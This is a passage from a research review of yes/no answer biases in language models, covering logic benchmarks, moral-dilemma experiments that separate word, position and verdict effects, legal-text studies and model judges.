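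Larger models tended to be less biased, but the decline was uneven. In the Qwen3 family, the size of the bias fell from 0.84 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to 0.17 in the largest, with 32 billion. However, it rose from 0.28 at 8 billion parameters to 0.39 at 14 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it was 0.16 at 270 million parameters, 0.75 at 1 billion and 0.03 at 27 billion.

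DeepSeek-R1 was an apparent exception, with biases of 0.39 at 7 billion parameters, 0.82 at 14 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. But the smallest DeepSeek model answered neither Yes nor No to 61.5% of the prompts. Those replies counted as errors, which limited how high Acc(Yes), and therefore the bias, could be. With only three sizes, the family provides little evidence that bias grows with size.

### What Yes means after a negated question

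The wording of affirmative questions hardly mattered. Across all the models, accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% for every form. Negated questions were harder, and one form stood out:

| Negated question | Accuracy across all models |
|---|---|
| Is it false that...? | 58.4% |
| Is it not probable that...? | 56.5% |
| Is it incorrect that...? | 56.0% |
| Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 48.8% |
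| Does it not follow that...? | 29.2% |

Some of the strongest models had the largest drops. Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 percentage points lower on "Does it not follow that...?" than on the other negated forms.

Hasan and colleagues then tested whether the word *not* was responsible. They compared questions containing *incorrect* or *invalid* with otherwise identical questions containing *not correct* or *not valid*. Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix *in-* and 33.6% with *not*. The gap was much wider for some models, including Sonnet 4.6 (61 points) and Gemma 4 12B (64 points). Four small models did slightly better with *not*.

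Hasan and colleagues point out that a question like "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" is ambiguous. It can be a request for agreement, in which case Yes means that Savir probably will be there, but the benchmark treats Yes as meaning the opposite.

The published figures for Gemma 4 12B fit the first reading. The model answered Yes to 75.6% of the questions with *not correct* or *not valid* and was right on 13.7% of them. Since 11 of the 15 templates are valid, it must have answered Yes to about 92% of the valid inferences and 30% of the fallacies. It distinguished valid inferences from fallacies quite well, but answered as if the questions asked whether the conclusion followed.

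Gemma 4 12B's sensitivity on these questions is about −1.9. A bias cannot produce a value that far below zero. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, a bias shifts every answer in the same direction, whereas a sensitivity below zero means that a model says Yes more often when Yes is wrong than when it is right. By the benchmark's marking, Gemma 4 12B did this. If Yes instead meant agreement that the conclusion followed, the same answers would give a sensitivity of about +1.9.

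Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) studied this ambiguity in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. Eight models judged moral stories in six languages, beginning each reply with Yes or No and continuing with a full sentence. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 5, then read the sentences, including its own, to determine the judgment each expressed. The opening word conflicted with the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. The second figure assumes that Yes affirms the term in the question, so that Yes to "Do you not agree?" means "I agree".

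In English, the meaning of Yes depended on how the question was phrased. When questions began "Don't you think", 99% of the models' answers fitted the assumption that Yes means "I do". When they began "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose", only 22% did, and Yes usually meant "I do not". Huang and colleagues therefore advise against treating the first word of an answer to a negative question as the model's judgment.

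That advice applies to "Does it not follow that...?", since Hasan and colleagues recorded only the first word of each reply. The 29.2% may combine logical errors with correct judgments that the scoring reversed, and we can't tell how many of each there were without the full sentences. Questions with *invalid* or *incorrect* do not have this problem.

A wrong answer about a clear negated sentence does not prove that the model failed to process it. Laubrock tested six models before and after the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Simple classifiers could identify almost perfectly, from each model's internal activity, whether a negated statement was true. Several models still answered badly until the additional training corrected their answers.

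### When a conclusion does not follow but may still be true

Another problem with the scoring of fallacies is that a conclusion that does not follow may still be true, as in the example of the closed museum. When the premise is "Savir might be at the party" and the question is "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", the benchmark counts Yes as correct. A careful reasoner could answer No because the premise leaves the matter open.

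Hasan and colleagues call their fallacies uncontroversial, and it is uncontroversial that the conclusions do not follow. Treating the conclusions as false goes further, and how reasonable that is depends on the fallacy. If all anyone knows is that Savir will probably attend, it is false that he is certain to attend. But knowing only that he might attend does not settle whether he probably will.

A third answer would remove the difficulty. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether, given a premise, a claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. For instance, if the premise is that John did not visit one place, it cannot be determined whether he visited a different place. Three models, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were more than 85% accurate on every test. The other four were below 60% when the premise and the claim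 described different events. The sentences were simpler than those of Hasan and colleagues and had no words such as *probably*, but the results suggest that some of the same models can tell "false" from "not established".

To see how much the marking could matter, imagine a model that makes no errors of logic but interprets the negated questions differently. It says that a conclusion is false, incorrect or not probable only if the premises rule the conclusion out. It also treats "Does it not follow that...?" as a request for agreement. With equal numbers of all five question forms, it would be marked right on four-fifths of the negated questions about valid inferences but only one-fifth of those about fallacies. The table compares it with two real models:

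| Model | Valid, affirmative | Valid, negated | Fallacy, affirmative | Fallacy, negated | Bias | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.980 | 0.372 | −0.20 | 0.675 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.892 | 0.762 | 0.870 | 0.248 | −0.25 | 0.570 |

The imagined model reasons perfectly and has no preference between Yes and No, yet it scores as biased towards No, with a floor of only 0.60. The two real models' scores follow a similar pattern, so they could come largely from how the models interpreted the questions.

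One way to avoid the problem is to use only the affirmative questions. Calculated from the published tables, the bias of Opus 4.7 then changes from −0.25 to 0.892 − 0.870 = +0.02, that of Gemma 4 31B from −0.20 to almost exactly zero, and that of Gemma 4 12B from −0.13 to +0.23. In all, the bias changes sign for four of the 29 models. But affirmative questions alone cannot separate a bias toward a word from a tendency to accept conclusions. The score for Opus 4.7 could reflect a bias toward the word No that cancels a tendency to accept too many conclusions.

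Questions about validity are a better check, because "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" has a clear right answer for a fallacy. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy was 1.00 on the affirmative and negated validity questions together, so it showed no bias on them. Its accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.88 on the three forms that ask about truth, correctness or the claim itself.

We can also estimate from the tables where Gemma 4 31B made its errors. Out of every 100 questions containing *incorrect* or *invalid*, about 27 concerned fallacies and had Yes as the right answer. The model answered Yes to 18 of the 100 and made eight or nine mistakes overall, so nearly every mistake must have been a No to a fallacy. Since it made almost no mistakes with *invalid*, the errors must have come from *incorrect*. It therefore answered Yes to nearly all the fallacies when asked whether the conclusion was invalid, but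 to only a little over a third when asked whether it was incorrect. That distinction is reasonable, but the benchmark scored it as a bias towards No.

By the same calculation, Opus 4.7, by contrast, answered Yes to only about 28% of the fallacies across the two wordings. Even if all those Yes answers were to questions with *invalid*, it wrongly answered No to more than 40% of the fallacies with that wording. Yet it rejected 87% of the fallacies in affirmative questions. Some of its measured lean towards No is therefore probably real, although the published tables do not show how much.

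Validity questions also do not help every model. GPT-oss 120B had an accuracy of 0.63 on them and 0.85 on questions about truth. The phrase "invalid to conclude" may be difficult for a model even though it is more precise.

Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor using only the affirmative questions, to address the broader objection that their negated questions create the bias. The new floor had a correlation of 0.90 with the original. Ten models exceeded 0.5 instead of nine, and the most biased models still did worst. The floor of Qwen3 0.6B, for example, fell from 0.095 to 0.030.

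This is a good reply for the strongly biased models. A model that accepts 97% of fallacies in plain affirmative questions has a serious problem however one scores the negated ones. But a high correlation means only that models keep roughly the same relative positions, and their scores can still change a lot. Opus 4.7's floor rises from 0.570 to 0.870, and Gemma 4 31B's from 0.675 to 0.977. The choice of questions can therefore determine whether the best models appear biased at all.

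Answering No to Wang and Shi's question, "Can we infer that...?", means that the conclusion is unsupported, not that it is false. But because the question is affirmative, a model would answer Yes too often if it were biased toward the word Yes or if it accepted conclusions too readily.

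## Separating the answer word, its position and the affirmative verdict

A bias score measures how far a model leans towards Yes or No, but doesn't show whether the cause is the answer word, its position or the verdict it gives. When a question ends with "Answer yes or no", the word "yes" is both the first option and the answer that affirms what the question asks. A model biased against the first option will answer No too often, and so will a model biased against affirming. Using "no or yes" in half of the questions would cancel the effect of the first bias but not the second.

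### A lean towards No in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reported a yes-no bias in advice about moral dilemmas. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, according to their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. Some prompts had the models advise a person facing a dilemma, and others had them answer as a research participant. The first study compared them with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, preferring inaction to action more often.

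A preference for doing nothing can look like a preference for the word No. For example, answering No to "Should I report my colleague?" is also advice to do nothing. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues therefore varied the phrasing while keeping the physical action the same. The models other than GPT-4o tended to answer No, so the phrasing changed their advice. A model with this bias might answer No to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?", which is contradictory advice.

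The human participants had an omission bias but no yes-no bias. Cheung told 404 Media that this made the models' yes-no bias surprising. The paper suggests that companies may introduce this bias when they fine-tune their models to behave well.

Rewording the question distinguishes a tendency to answer No from a preference for inaction, but it does not show whether the models favoured the word "no", its usual position after "yes", or rejecting what the question proposed.

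### Crossing the question with the printed order

Huang designed an experiment to separate these possibilities, using 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues, 19 of them word for word. The experiment tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them at several reasoning levels, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

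The basic questions differ by one word. After the story, the prompt asks either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a particular action, followed by "Answer ONLY with yes or no." Someone who approves of the action should answer Yes to the first question and No to the second, and someone who opposes it should do the reverse. Either way, half of the answers are Yes. Huang can therefore measure a lean without knowing the right answer to a dilemma:

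contrast = share of Yes answers − share of No answers

Both shares are averages over the approve and oppose questions. The contrast uses the same scale as the bias score and is 0 for a model that answers consistently.

Huang also asked every question with the options in the opposite order, "no or yes". A preference for the first option raises the share of Yes answers when "yes" comes first and lowers it when "no" comes first. A preference for the word "yes" raises the share in both orders. Averaging the two contrasts leaves the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of position:

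word term = (contrast with "yes" first + contrast with "no" first) ÷ 2

position term = (contrast with "yes" first − contrast with "no" first) ÷ 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a contrast of −0.908 when "yes" came first. Huang's published terms imply a contrast of −0.484 when "no" came first. The calculation is:

word term = (−0.908 − 0.484) ÷ 2 = −0.696

position term = (−0.908 + 0.484) ÷ 2 = −0.212

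The contrast in the usual order is the sum of the two terms (−0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21). The negative position term, −0.21, means that the model favoured the last option. It answered Yes to about 5% of the questions when "yes" came first and about 26% when "yes" came last. Even then it leaned heavily towards No, so the printed order explains less than a quarter of the original contrast.

These figures rest on incomplete data. Huang compared answers in sets of four, one for each combination of verb and order, but only 736 of the 1,728 sets had four readable answers. Most of the missing answers came from questions that ended "no or yes". For those questions, the program could not read 44% of the replies about opposing the action and 27% of those about approving it. It read more than 95% of the replies to questions in the usual order. The large contrast in the usual order is therefore better supported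 than the estimates of how much of it comes from the word and how much from its position.

The order mattered much more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Huang gave it pairs of questions like those in the study by Cheung and colleagues, where Yes to one and No to the other recommend the same course of action. When the prompt ended "yes or no", the model answered No to both questions more often than Yes to both, by 94 percentage points. When it ended "no or yes", the gap was 22 points. Sonnet 4.5's gap fell only from 94 points to 79. A test that always puts "yes" first would give the two models the same score, even though position, measured as half the change between the two orders, accounts for 36 of Haiku 4.5's 94 points and only about 8 of Sonnet 4.5's.

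### Replacing the words with letters

The word term still combines two things, because in a yes-or-no question the word "yes" always affirms. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with letters. One prompt ended "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no." Other versions swapped the letters, the order or both:

| Instruction | Affirmative answer | Its place |
|---|---|---|
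| A for yes or B for no | A | First |
| B for no or A for yes | A | Last |
| B for yes or A for no | B | First |
| A for no or B for yes | B | Last |

Each instruction appeared with both "approve" and "oppose", making eight versions in all. Across the eight, A means yes as often as no, and the affirmative answer comes first as often as last. A model that only prefers A, or only prefers the first option, will therefore give equal numbers of affirmative and negative answers. If a model gives more affirmative answers than negative ones, it has what Huang calls verdict attachment, measured as the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones.

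Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was only +0.04, with an interval that included zero. Its strong lean towards No had depended on the answer words. But it also preferred B to A by 0.40, so the test would have given a misleading result if A had always meant yes. Only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had enough readable replies to contribute to this result. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a similar sensitivity when they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

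Huang tried twelve other pairs of labels, including numerals, symbols and the words for yes and no in several languages. Models tended to prefer one label more strongly when the pair resembled real words for yes and no. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 favoured "2" over "1" by 0.23 and "I do not" over "I do" by 0.60. This supports the idea that models favour or avoid the words themselves.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern to Sonnet 4.5. On the ordinary questions its contrast was −0.08, so it appeared to have almost no bias. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, which means it gave an affirmative answer about 71% of the time, while a consistent model would do so exactly half the time.

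The table shows the eight models that Huang tested without reasoning. It leaves out the two Google models, which always reasoned before they answered. Because of rounding, the word and position terms may not add up exactly to the contrast.

| Model | Contrast, "yes" first | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
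| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

The four models with the largest contrasts had almost no verdict attachment, and the three with the largest verdict attachment had contrasts close to zero. Ranking these models by contrast would therefore poorly indicate which ones favour affirmative verdicts.

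Luna's verdict attachment was between +0.16 and +0.42 for all five pairs of labels that Huang tested in this way, at each of three reasoning settings. Sonnet 5's may depend on the labels, since it was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

With only 18 dilemmas, the estimates are also imprecise. Huang calculated the 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the dilemmas, but simulations suggested that such intervals would contain the true value about 90% of the time. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Of 276 estimates, 139 had an interval that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about 14. Some of the small effects are therefore probably false positives, but Luna's +0.42 (interval +0.27 to +0.58) is too large to dismiss as one.

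### Why flipping the question misses it

Testers often check for a bias by flipping the question, as Huang did by changing "approve" to "oppose". This removes the effect of the model's opinion of the action, but "yes" is still the affirmative answer to both questions, so the measured bias combines the effects of the word, its position and the affirmative verdict. If these effects run in opposite directions, they can cancel. Also reversing the printed order of the answers removes only the effect of position.

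According to Huang, Luna's small contrast conceals its bias toward the affirmative verdict. If the effects add up, Luna must also have had a bias of about the same size against the word "yes". Its word term was −0.03, so a bias of 0.42 toward affirming would imply a bias of about 0.45 against the word.

The results with Huang's other labels weaken this explanation. When the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, with their meanings swapped in half of the prompts, Luna had almost no preference for either word (+0.02), but its verdict attachment was still +0.36. With "I do" and "I do not", it preferred "I do" by 0.29. A model that avoids saying yes should also have avoided the Chinese word for yes and "I do". The longer instruction, which spells out what each label means, may itself make affirmative answers more likely. In that case, Luna had no large hidden verdict attachment on the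 ordinary questions, and its behavior changes with the answer format.

### The wording of the flipped question

"Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, because a person with no view could reasonably say they neither approve nor oppose. Huang's method would count that as a lean towards No. Huang gives reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the results. Models nearly always chose a course when they could answer in their own words. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini also both found nearly all the dilemmas close, yet their word terms differed widely, at −0.70 and +0.01.

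Huang also repeated the experiment on three models with a different kind of flip, asking about each of the two available courses of action in turn instead of changing one verb. One might ask, for instance, "Should she report him?" and then "Should she keep quiet?" The lean towards No became slightly stronger in Sonnet 4.5, where the contrast went from −0.91 to −0.96, and clearly stronger in Haiku 4.5, from −0.74 to −0.94.

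Luna's results changed much more:

| GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning | Approve or oppose | One course or the other |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast, "yes" first | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Word term | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Verdict attachment, A and B | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| Verdict attachment, 1 and 2 | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| Verdict attachment, plus and minus | +0.39 | +0.13 |

All three intervals for verdict attachment in the last column include zero. Luna's answers are noisy, and only 86% of them matched when Huang asked it identical questions on two occasions. But its average judgments hardly changed between the two, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to questions about approving and opposing, and does not establish a general preference for affirming.

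One result did hold with both kinds of flip. Using letters instead of "yes" and "no" moved Luna towards the affirmative answer by about 0.4 (from −0.03 to +0.42 with one kind, and from −0.29 to +0.13 with the other).

### Close dilemmas show more bias

The size of the contrast also depends on which dilemmas a tester chooses. To measure how strongly each model favoured one action over the other, Huang asked for ratings instead of a choice. A typical question was how morally acceptable an action would be, from 0 to 10. Huang asked about both actions, varying the scale and wording in 24 ways. The difference between the two actions' average ratings gives a stance from −1 to +1, where 0 means the model rated them equally.

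When a model strongly preferred one course, it usually gave consistent answers to the flipped questions. When the ratings were close, its answers often conflicted. Huang described this with a logistic curve, which gives the share of answers that choose the course favoured by weighing costs and benefits:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(stance ± m) ÷ s))

The number m is the model's susceptibility to the bias. Huang adds m when choosing the course means answering Yes and subtracts m when it means answering No. The number s describes how decisive the model is. At smaller values of s, a slight preference is enough to settle the answer.

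For the word effect in Opus 5 without reasoning, the fitted values were m = −0.23 and s = 0.22. With a stance of 0, the formula gives a share of 26% when choosing the course means Yes and 74% when it means No, a gap of 48 percentage points. With a stance of −0.89, which is how the model rated one of the dilemmas, the shares are about 1% and 5%, a gap of 4 points. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but in the second the model's opinion is strong enough to determine nearly every answer.

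A near-zero contrast is therefore more informative when more dilemmas are near a tie. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so a word or position bias could easily have appeared, but neither did. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, so its contrast of −0.03 is weak evidence of how it would behave on harder choices. Its fit suggests a preference for "no" and an opposing preference for the first option.

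Huang tested the curve by predicting Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. The word term was predicted to be −0.44 and was observed at −0.49, while the position term was predicted to be −0.37 and was observed at −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. Reusing the position term from the original dilemmas gave a more accurate prediction than the curve did. The experiment supports the general link between close choices and bias better than it supports this exact formula.

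The same may be true of logic questions. A model with a strong preference for Yes or No may still judge easy arguments correctly, so the preference may appear only on harder ones. A difference in bias between two sets of questions could then reflect a difference in difficulty.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. In Sonnet 4.5, the stronger effect of labels resembling yes and no also disappeared.

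At the maximum reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6's position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word term hardly changed, from −0.15 to −0.16. Two problems weaken this comparison. The program rejected about 2,400 answers because the model had put them in bold with a full stop, and including them reduces the word term to −0.11. Huang also collected the maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and the model's behaviour had changed over the summer even though its name stayed the same. A related measure of position bias halved between June and August, from −0.18 to −0.09.

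More reasoning did not steadily reduce the bias in GPT-5.4 mini, whose contrast was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high setting. Luna's contrast stayed almost the same at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, but its verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22.

Luna often did not reason about the yes-or-no questions, so its flat contrast does not show that reasoning failed to help on them. Even at the high setting, it used no reasoning tokens on 62% of those questions, compared with 21% of the lettered ones. Other models also did not follow the requested setting. Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls at low effort, and Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven tokens of an 8,000-token budget in one configuration. Comparing a model with and without reasoning therefore requires checking how much it reasoned.

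### Asking for an answer in the model's own words

A tester can also avoid answer words and labels. Huang asked models what they would do and told them to state one course of action without using yes, no or a letter. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read each reply and recorded which course the model had chosen, or that it had chosen neither.

The models rarely avoided the choice. Of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, 97.5% received the same definite verdict from both judges. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had chosen a course, not which one. Reordering or renaming the judges' options did not reverse any verdict. Huang also read 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and disagreed with a judge about the direction of a definite choice only once.

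High agreement between the judges shows that the replies were easy to classify, but the choices could still be biased. To check this, Huang compared the choices with the graded ratings, which also avoid a yes-or-no answer. Across the dilemmas, the median correlation between the two was 0.87, so models usually chose the course they had rated more acceptable. But a correlation would not detect a constant shift. If asking for a decision made a model slightly more willing to act in every dilemma, the dilemmas would keep the same order and the correlation could remain high.

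After Huang averaged the yes-or-no answers over both verbs and both orders, their median correlation with the free-text choices was the same, 0.87. For most models, the balanced yes-or-no questions therefore ranked the dilemmas about as well as free text did. The weakest match was 0.70, for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. That model answered No to nearly everything when "yes" came first, so its judgment of the dilemmas hardly affected those answers and averaging could not recover it.

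## Which answer models favour on ordinary questions, and why

Experiments with ordinary yes-or-no questions, which contain no words like *possible* or *certain*, have found biases in both directions. Dentella and colleagues found that models leaned strongly towards Yes on questions about grammar, while Cheung and colleagues found that models leaned towards No on moral dilemmas. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* reports that the bias varied greatly among 16 models answering questions about world knowledge.

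Findings disagree partly because models differ and partly because experimenters compare the answers with different baselines, such as the right answers, the answers to a reversed question, or the answers to the same question in another format. Published counts from an experiment with legal documents show that the same model can lean towards No by one comparison and towards Yes by another.

### Legal passages and the word No

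In the experiment with legal passages, Braun compared yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this clause valid?", with a neutral choice between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Braun also asked whether a model agreed or disagreed that a clause was valid.

In English, all five models answered No to the plain question more often than they chose the second label in the neutral one. The increase ranged from 31% (Llama 3.3 70B) to 203% (Mistral Small 24B). Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

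Braun concludes that four of the five models favoured the word No, whatever it meant, based on the same comparison for the disagreement question. But answering No to that question means agreeing, so it corresponds to the first label. Llama 3.1 8B had chosen the first label for 2,915 of the 3,394 English passages and the second for 479, so to be consistent it should have answered No to the disagreement question 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times, which is more than 479 but less than half of 2,915.

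The table below, calculated from Braun's counts, matches the answers by meaning. It gives the share of English passages for which each model's answer amounted to the second label.

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it valid?" (No) | "Do you agree?" (No) | "Do you disagree?" (Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
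| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

Every model rejected the first label more often in the yes-or-no questions than in the neutral one, whether rejecting it meant writing No or Yes. A preference for the word No would have lowered the figures in the last column, so Braun's conclusion does not follow from these counts. The difference may come from the neutral question, which always listed the same label first. A preference for the first option would have led models to choose that label too often.

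A better test leaves out the neutral question. For each passage, a consistent model answers Yes to exactly one of the agreement and disagreement questions, so half of its answers to the two should be Yes. The actual shares were:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
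| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned towards Yes in English, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. All five leaned towards Yes in Polish, and the German results were mixed.

A model that usually agreed could also say Yes too often if it misread "disagree" as "agree". That may explain the English results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. It can't explain those for Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B, which said No to most of the agreement questions. If they had misread "disagree", they would have said No to most of the disagreement questions too, but they mostly said Yes.

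Neither comparison takes into account which answers were correct. Braun reports that the number of correct No answers often rose by a larger percentage than the number of incorrect ones, so some of the shift towards No corrected earlier mistakes.

### Opinions and everyday choices

An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, found little human-like acquiescence. It tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions covering several biases. According to Hasan and colleagues, the models generally did not reproduce the human patterns.

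This result is weak evidence either way. Braun notes that only 176 of those questions concerned acquiescence. The models were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation, and the yes-or-no versions were ambiguous negative questions, such as one about news that began "wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer".

Parikh's questions about personal decisions have no right answers either, but asking about both options reveals some contradictions. If a user is choosing between the names Luna and Willow, only one can be the better choice, so a model that always prefers one will answer Yes half the time.

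On average, the models answered Yes to 31% of these questions. They answered Yes 48% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the name in question, and 71% of the time when the question was "Should I go with Luna?". Both names could be good enough, so the 71% is not evidence of a bias towards Yes. A model may also have no preference between two cat names, so the 31% is not clear evidence of a bias towards No. Someone who read a sample of the longer replies judged that 24 of the 47 that opened with No were really refusals or meant "it depends".

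Individual models differ widely behind these averages, and some of the differences match what Huang found with moral dilemmas. The table shows Huang's contrasts as shares of Yes answers, for models that did not reason and with "yes" printed first. A consistent model that always took a side would answer Yes half the time in the first and last columns.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Better choice, one option mentioned | Better choice, both mentioned |
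|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 24% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 21% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51% | 41% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 59% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 84% | 79% |

Sonnet 4.5 said Yes least often in both experiments, and Sonnet 5 said it most often. So a model's lean carries over to some extent from one kind of question to another, but the size of the lean does not. Sonnet 5 was close to balanced on the dilemmas but showed a clear affirmation bias in the last column, where it endorsed 79% of the options. If we pair its answers about the two options, at least 58% of the pairs must be two Yeses, which contradict each other.

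Small changes in wording also had large effects. Adding "right?" to a statement such as "Luna is the better choice" produced 41% agreement on average, compared with 68% for "maybe?". Parikh then replaced Yes and No with the letters A and B, swapping their meanings in half of the prompts. In some models, this removed most of the extra agreement after "right?", which fell from 32 percentage points to 4 in MythoMax 13B and from 24 to 6 in Phi-4. These models had mostly been writing the word Yes more often, rather than agreeing more. Of the 49 models that clearly agreed less after "right?", 48 still agreed less when answering with letters.

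### Models that judge other text

Automated judges favour one answer less strongly. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge whether answers were true, texts were toxic, sentences were grammatical, and replies gave usable help with a prohibited goal. They asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

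A positive bias score means that a model said Yes relatively often, and a negative score means that it did so relatively rarely. All four Llama models had positive scores, from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and all four OpenAI models had negative scores, from −0.6 to −1.4. The six Qwen models ranged from −18.2 to +2.2.

Hwang and colleagues describe these leans as properties of the model families, which is a strong description for such small numbers. The task mattered at least as much for most models. Grammar questions shifted answers towards Yes by 3.3 points and toxicity questions by 2.7, while questions about truth and prohibited help shifted them towards No by about 3. Dentella and colleagues reported a bias in the same direction as the grammar result, but many times larger.

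A model with a small overall lean can still be an unreliable judge. Llama 3.2 1B had a bias score of +0.2, yet it contradicted itself on 66% of the items. Answering Yes to both forms is as contradictory as answering No to both, but the two cancel out in the bias score.

### Opposite leans in one model

Several of these experiments tested GPT-4o, so comparing its results can help show which findings conflict. It was almost balanced on Braun's English agree/disagree questions, and its bias score as a judge was only −0.6. Cheung and colleagues found that it was an exception to the lean towards No on moral dilemmas. On Parikh's everyday choices, it answered Yes to 57% of the options when the prompt mentioned both and 79% when the prompt mentioned one.

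Braun, Parikh, and Hwang and colleagues all used written answers, so the choice between written answers and relative probabilities can't explain these differences. They may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but their questions also differed in relevant ways. A model can approve of a cat's name without knowing anything about it, whereas a factual question may require knowledge the model lacks. GPT-4o leaned towards No on such factual questions.

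The negative results of Lu and colleagues are also compatible with a lean towards Yes. They found that models supported fewer statements in a yes-or-no format than in ratings. This only compares the two formats, so a model could show the same difference and still say Yes too often.

Results conflict only if the same model leans towards Yes in one and towards No in another, on similar questions and by the same standard for what counts as too many Yeses. These experiments contain few such cases. They do show that models don't all lean the same way, since Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 behaved very differently on identical questions.

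### Answering No for lack of knowledge

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon examined whether models default to No when they don't know the answer. They tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o) on seven sets of factual questions.

The researchers first tested what each model knew without asking it for Yes or No. On some questions, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know"; on others, it gave a short answer or replied "Unanswerable". For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions on which the model's choice stayed the same. They then sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or said it could not answer.

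The researchers then asked the questions in two formats. One required Yes or No, and the other offered two options that spelled out the corresponding answers. For each format they calculated the accuracy gap, which is Hasan and colleagues' bias score with the sign reversed:

gap = Acc(No) − Acc(Yes)

negative bias score = ½ × (gap with Yes or No − gap with spelled-out options)

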